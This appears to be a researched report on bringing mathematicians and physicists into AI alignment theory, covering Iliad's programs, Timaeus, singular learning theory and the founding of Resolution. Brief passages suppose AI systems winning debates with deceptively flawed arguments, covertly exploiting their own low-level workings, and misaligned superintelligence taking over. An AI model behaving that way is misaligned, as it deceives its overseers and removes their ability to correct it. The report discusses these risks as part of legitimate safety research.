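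On this schedule, all four cohorts overlapped in the first days of December 2026. The fall fellows were due to finish on 4 December, and the last two cohorts will continue until February and March 2027, so it is too early to judge the research.

Short AI timelines are a good reason to start a fellowship in October instead of January, but they also favor research that produces results quickly, and new mathematics often takes years. They are a stronger argument for programs that recruit people who already know the mathematics and only need to learn where to apply it.

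### People who moved

Leon Lang made such a move. He worked on abstract information theory and on equivariant networks, whose outputs change predictably when the input shifts or rotates. His doctorate at the University of Amsterdam was on AI safety, specifically the risks of training models with human feedback. He is now Iliad's head of curriculum development, responsible for the content of the Intensive.

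Paul Riechers, the founder of Simplex, came from computational mechanics. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who now writes on SLT and alignment, and Jacob Tsimerman, of OpenAI's safety team, came from mathematics.

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a physics doctoral student described the difficulty of getting into AI safety research. The student worked on field theory, had often taught themselves the background for a new project, and expected AI to kill everyone. They were willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with ambitious theoretical ideas, but had no AI research idea of their own. The only way in they knew of was MATS, where they feared they would end up working on the easy problems Wentworth had described.

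The replies differed. One person suggested the PIBBSS fellowship. Another advised the student to think about minds and AI from scratch, talk with other physicists and study the existing field as an anthropologist might study aliens. A third thought MATS was worthwhile even if the project turned out to be useless, because fellows can argue with one another about what matters and change direction later. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the theory of agents, objected that such a project would use up the student's motivation and surround them with people working on easy problems. He would have preferred to give the student $30,000 a year to think independently.

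### What theorists bring and what it costs

The clearest benefit is a stock of tools that already work elsewhere. One of the residency's suggested topics was the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that drift in some direction while random collisions scatter them. Applied to training, it describes many runs of noisy gradient descent at once. If p is the density of runs at each parameter setting, L the loss and T the strength of the noise, then

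∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L) + T∇²p

The first term on the right moves the runs downhill and the second spreads them out. If the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, the density eventually becomes proportional to e^(−L/T). A Bayesian posterior with n samples and a flat prior is roughly proportional to e^(−nL), which is the same expression with T = 1/n.

A physicist can therefore quickly see why SGD might resemble Bayesian learning, as SLT's account of training assumes. The derivation also shows that the resemblance may fail, because the noise in real SGD varies with position and direction, and engineers usually stop training long before the density could settle. Someone without a physics background might take months to understand this.

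Theorists also bring a habit of checking exactly what a theorem proves, so they are likely to notice when an argument claims more. One such gap appeared in Iliad's materials for a course designed for mathematicians. The materials describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a little for each swap around this circle until it had paid a lot and gained nothing. The materials concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximizing a consistent measure of value. A commenter objected that this was wrong and that the materials did not address a well-known critique, which the commenter had written. Another participant agreed that the critique made a true and important point, but thought the theorem's assumptions hold for many tasks people want done.

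But rigor can't guarantee that a problem matters. In the discussion of Gietelink Oldenziel's reply, one critic argued that SLT, mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience all describe minds at the wrong level. Studying a calculator's transistors would teach someone little about arithmetic, and the critic thought the mathematics of a network's parameters likewise teaches little about what the network wants. Another participant answered that an AI that understood the lower level better than people do could exploit it without their noticing. The critic thought people couldn't prevent that anyway, and would do better to learn how to build an AI that didn't want to. This disagreement is hard to resolve in advance. The experiments with bracket strings, in which researchers changed which solution a network learned, suggest that lower-level theory can help people influence generalization, but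 those solutions are a long way from anything like a goal.

Mathematicians can retrain faster than most people because the mathematics takes longest to learn. The Intensive spends only one day on machine-learning engineering. That may be enough for pure theory, but the SLT group's first MATS stream gave priority to people who could program. A mathematician who wants to test a theory needs much more engineering practice or a collaborator.

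The financial and personal strain can be greater. Newcomers to alignment often live on short grants. A commenter who defended MATS in the discussion of Wentworth's essay agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive applications so early, and wanted some of them to get one or two years of unconditional funding. Another researcher blamed burnout earlier that year on the pressure to keep producing papers. Academics face steady pressure to publish too, and a theorist who leaves a university to escape it may find it again with less job security.

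Researchers who leave academia may also struggle to return, because a year of alignment work may produce little that a mathematics department values. The residency reduced this risk by letting exceptional applicants take part remotely and keep their academic posts. The Intensive and the Fellowship that replaced it are entirely in person, which is easier for a recent graduate than for an established professor.

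## 2026: Timaeus's leaders co-found Resolution

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and about $145,000. In its review of 2024, it reported eight staff, soon to be as many as twelve, and around $2.5 million for 2025.

Murfet had been Timaeus's research director from the start while holding a tenured post in pure mathematics at the University of Melbourne. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research there.

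Timaeus planned to apply its methods in 2025 to models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also run the noisy sampling on it. But a nonprofit of a dozen people can't train a leading commercial model, and companies rarely share the parameters of theirs. The Pythia models used in the experiments that appeared in 2026 were far smaller.

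### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who held the same title at the institute and previously worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had also helped found Timaeus, was not on the founding team.

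Two weeks later the founders learned that a friend had just started a company called Sequent, so they chose another name. Resolution said the new name refers to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a technique in algebraic geometry. Watanabe's theory depends on this technique, which changes coordinates to put a complicated minimum of the loss into a simpler form. Mathematicians can then read off the learning coefficient from that form.

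In July, Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The base is 43 times Timaeus's 2025 budget, although Resolution combines two groups and will presumably spend the money over several years.

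The target in the launch post was 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By about July, a job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* described an organization growing to more than 60 people in six months. The listing offered $198,000 a year for operations staff in Berkeley. Timaeus had offered $70,000 to $140,000 for remote research jobs starting in April 2025.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new group, although its launch post had called most of the leading AI companies' alignment work "essentially reactive". In *Import AI 461*, he argued that developers need better alignment techniques before AI systems start building their successors, and that an independent organization can raise the alarm if the leading companies do something dangerous.

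### The case for one large organization

Resolution wants principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in tests to also behave well in conditions nobody can control. This problem of generalization first drew safety researchers to singular learning theory (SLT).

One kind of reason would be a better science of deep learning. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Such theorems exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks, but it hopes to prove them under assumptions about training and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

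SLT is now a small part of the program. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would start with six areas: learning theory (which includes SLT), scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, and the study of "personas", or groups of traits that tend to occur together in a model. The founders don't think any single approach is likely to succeed, so they want to try many.

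They gave three main reasons for doing this in one organization. The first was that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. Timaeus's own record supports this.

The second was that ideas move too slowly between small groups. If groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have only six exchanges.

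Debate between AI systems shows why the founders expect their fields to depend on each other. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who hadn't seen it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument whose flaw neither side could find. The honest debater could insist that the argument was flawed but couldn't say where. Two AI systems could get stuck in the same way if training had taught them to build such arguments but not to find the flaws. Theorists of debate can describe this failure, but they need a theory of learning to know which of these skills a network will acquire.

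SLT has the opposite gap. It might show researchers when and how to intervene in training, which the founders compare to finding the knobs, but not where to set them. Scalable oversight could supply the settings. This is a good argument for collaboration but a weaker one for a merger, because the two groups developed the argument while in separate organizations.

The third reason was automation, for which size probably matters more. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from AI systems doing much of the research, which requires engineers and a lot of computing. Companies may also refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack good security. One organization can pay for that security once and spread the cost over many projects.

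A large organization could also make its researchers think alike, which the founders say has happened to safety research at the AI companies. To prevent this, they plan to give a few research directors wide control over their topics, hiring and culture. The directors will all report to Irving, however, and for now all the money comes from one funder.

### The agent foundations team

By early September, Resolution had also hired Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, who came from a different research tradition. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they would continue the theoretical work on minds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began.

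Gillen acknowledged that this work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and considered efforts to delay it generally a higher priority than technical research. The team joined partly to try using AI to speed up its work, though it did not know how much that would help. Gillen had also worried that a group devoted to automating research might improve AI's general abilities, but guessed that it would avoid this.

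In 2023, Timaeus promised institutional arrangements for handling research that might speed up AI. Resolution will publish openly by default after a "dual-use review", a check for results that could do harm as well as good. This is closer to that promise, although the launch post doesn't explain who conducts the review or which results would fail it.

### Who trains newcomers

When it was founded, Timaeus planned to spend part of its time bringing scientists into alignment through research projects. Resolution, by contrast, would hire experienced researchers at various levels but had no plans to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentoring. Its founders admitted that this could hurt such people's opportunities, and that its hiring could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers available to start other groups.

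The institute's alignment team had run a fund for outside researchers. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes the fund as worth £15 million, and it had grown to £30 million by Resolution's launch. Irving called that work a bet on building the field, and said Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines".

Training therefore falls mainly to MATS, Iliad's expanding programs and the universities. These can teach the mathematics, but a newcomer to SLT also needs a supervisor who has done research in it. There are few such people, and several now work at Resolution. When Murfet left Melbourne, he also gave up the usual way professors train people. The loss may be small if he and Hoogland keep mentoring at MATS, but if the new job leaves them no time, newcomers will have fewer experts to supervise them, even with more courses available.

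The policy has exceptions. Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers later. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside research and shared community infrastructure. The founders have asked for ideas about postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own agendas, and they expect other organizations, some not yet announced, to focus on training.

### Summits when researchers share a building

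The early summits brought together people who had no other reason to meet. Demski and Eisenstat both wrote papers for ODYSSEY, but they are now on the same team and no longer need a conference to exchange ideas.

Researchers who share an employer may also share its assumptions, and a conference can bring in people who reject them. At the third ILIAD conference, in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*. Part of the debate was about how Resolution's work is supposed to help. Yudkowsky thought that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

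Summits are also still the easier way to reach professors who would never move to Berkeley. So they probably matter less than before for collaboration among established alignment theorists, but about as much for recruiting and criticism.

### Whether to keep training human theorists

The founders pointed to AI's refutation in 2026 of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result that makes the value of this recruiting less certain. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the most pairs that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. AI systems that write code had also become good enough to run experiments. A student who spends years learning to prove theorems may therefore be learning a skill that will soon lose much of its value.

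Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because computers can often check whether a proof is right. He expects AI to improve at judgment and planning too, less than a few years later. When Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 29 June, he said superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years but could take ten. Someone starting a doctorate that summer would probably still be working on it in two to three years.

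Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects even less time. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling it. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI progress is accelerating. On that timescale, almost nobody who starts training now would contribute much.

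The argument for human theorists is that someone has to decide what to prove. Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and Irving considers creativity in choosing them a mark of the best theorists.

Irving gave an example of a definition the field lacks. Companies train a model on text, ask it to produce new data, train it on that data and repeat, in perhaps thousands of variations. He wants a mathematical model of this process that is simple enough to analyze but still reproduces its strange effects. One is subliminal learning, in which a model that likes owls generates strings of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers comes to like owls too. Given such a mathematical model, AI systems could propose conjectures about it, prove them and look for counterexamples. But if the mathematical model is badly chosen, a theorem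 about it could be correct and still reveal nothing about real training.

RESI, a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, makes a similar argument from cryptography. It wants to give AI safety definitions as precise as those in cryptography, and it says that definitions and methods develop together. Researchers may find the right concept while designing a new protocol, or learn from an impossibility proof that they need to restate the problem. If so, a person can't just write the definitions and leave the proofs to a machine.

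Mistakes of judgment are also harder to catch in alignment than in most research. Irving imagines that developers of superintelligence fail 20% of the time at making a model capable, and 20% of the time at aligning it. They can notice a weak model and try again, but a misaligned one may take over and leave them no second attempt. At that rate, the chance of getting through three generations safely is 0.8³, or about 51%. Automated researchers whose judgment is slightly off could lower that chance without anyone noticing.

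But definitions may not always be left to humans. Resolution plans to collect data on how its experts choose problems so that models can learn to do it. Its theorists would then be helping to train models to replace them. The founders believe models can eventually acquire this judgment.

The founders write that, for now, people acquire judgment through "long experience and intensive mentorship", which fits awkwardly with their hiring policy. If automated research lacks judgment, the field needs more people who have it, and Resolution has left most of their training to others. The founders see this difficulty, since they say that successful automation would make new ideas more valuable and that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations.

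The two sides disagree mostly about time. Retraining a mathematician or physicist may take only months, so it could be worthwhile even on short timelines. Training an undergraduate could take most of a decade, which is much riskier unless AI progress slows. Irving wants a measure of how quickly models are improving at work that can't be checked automatically, which would help settle the disagreement, but he didn't know of one.
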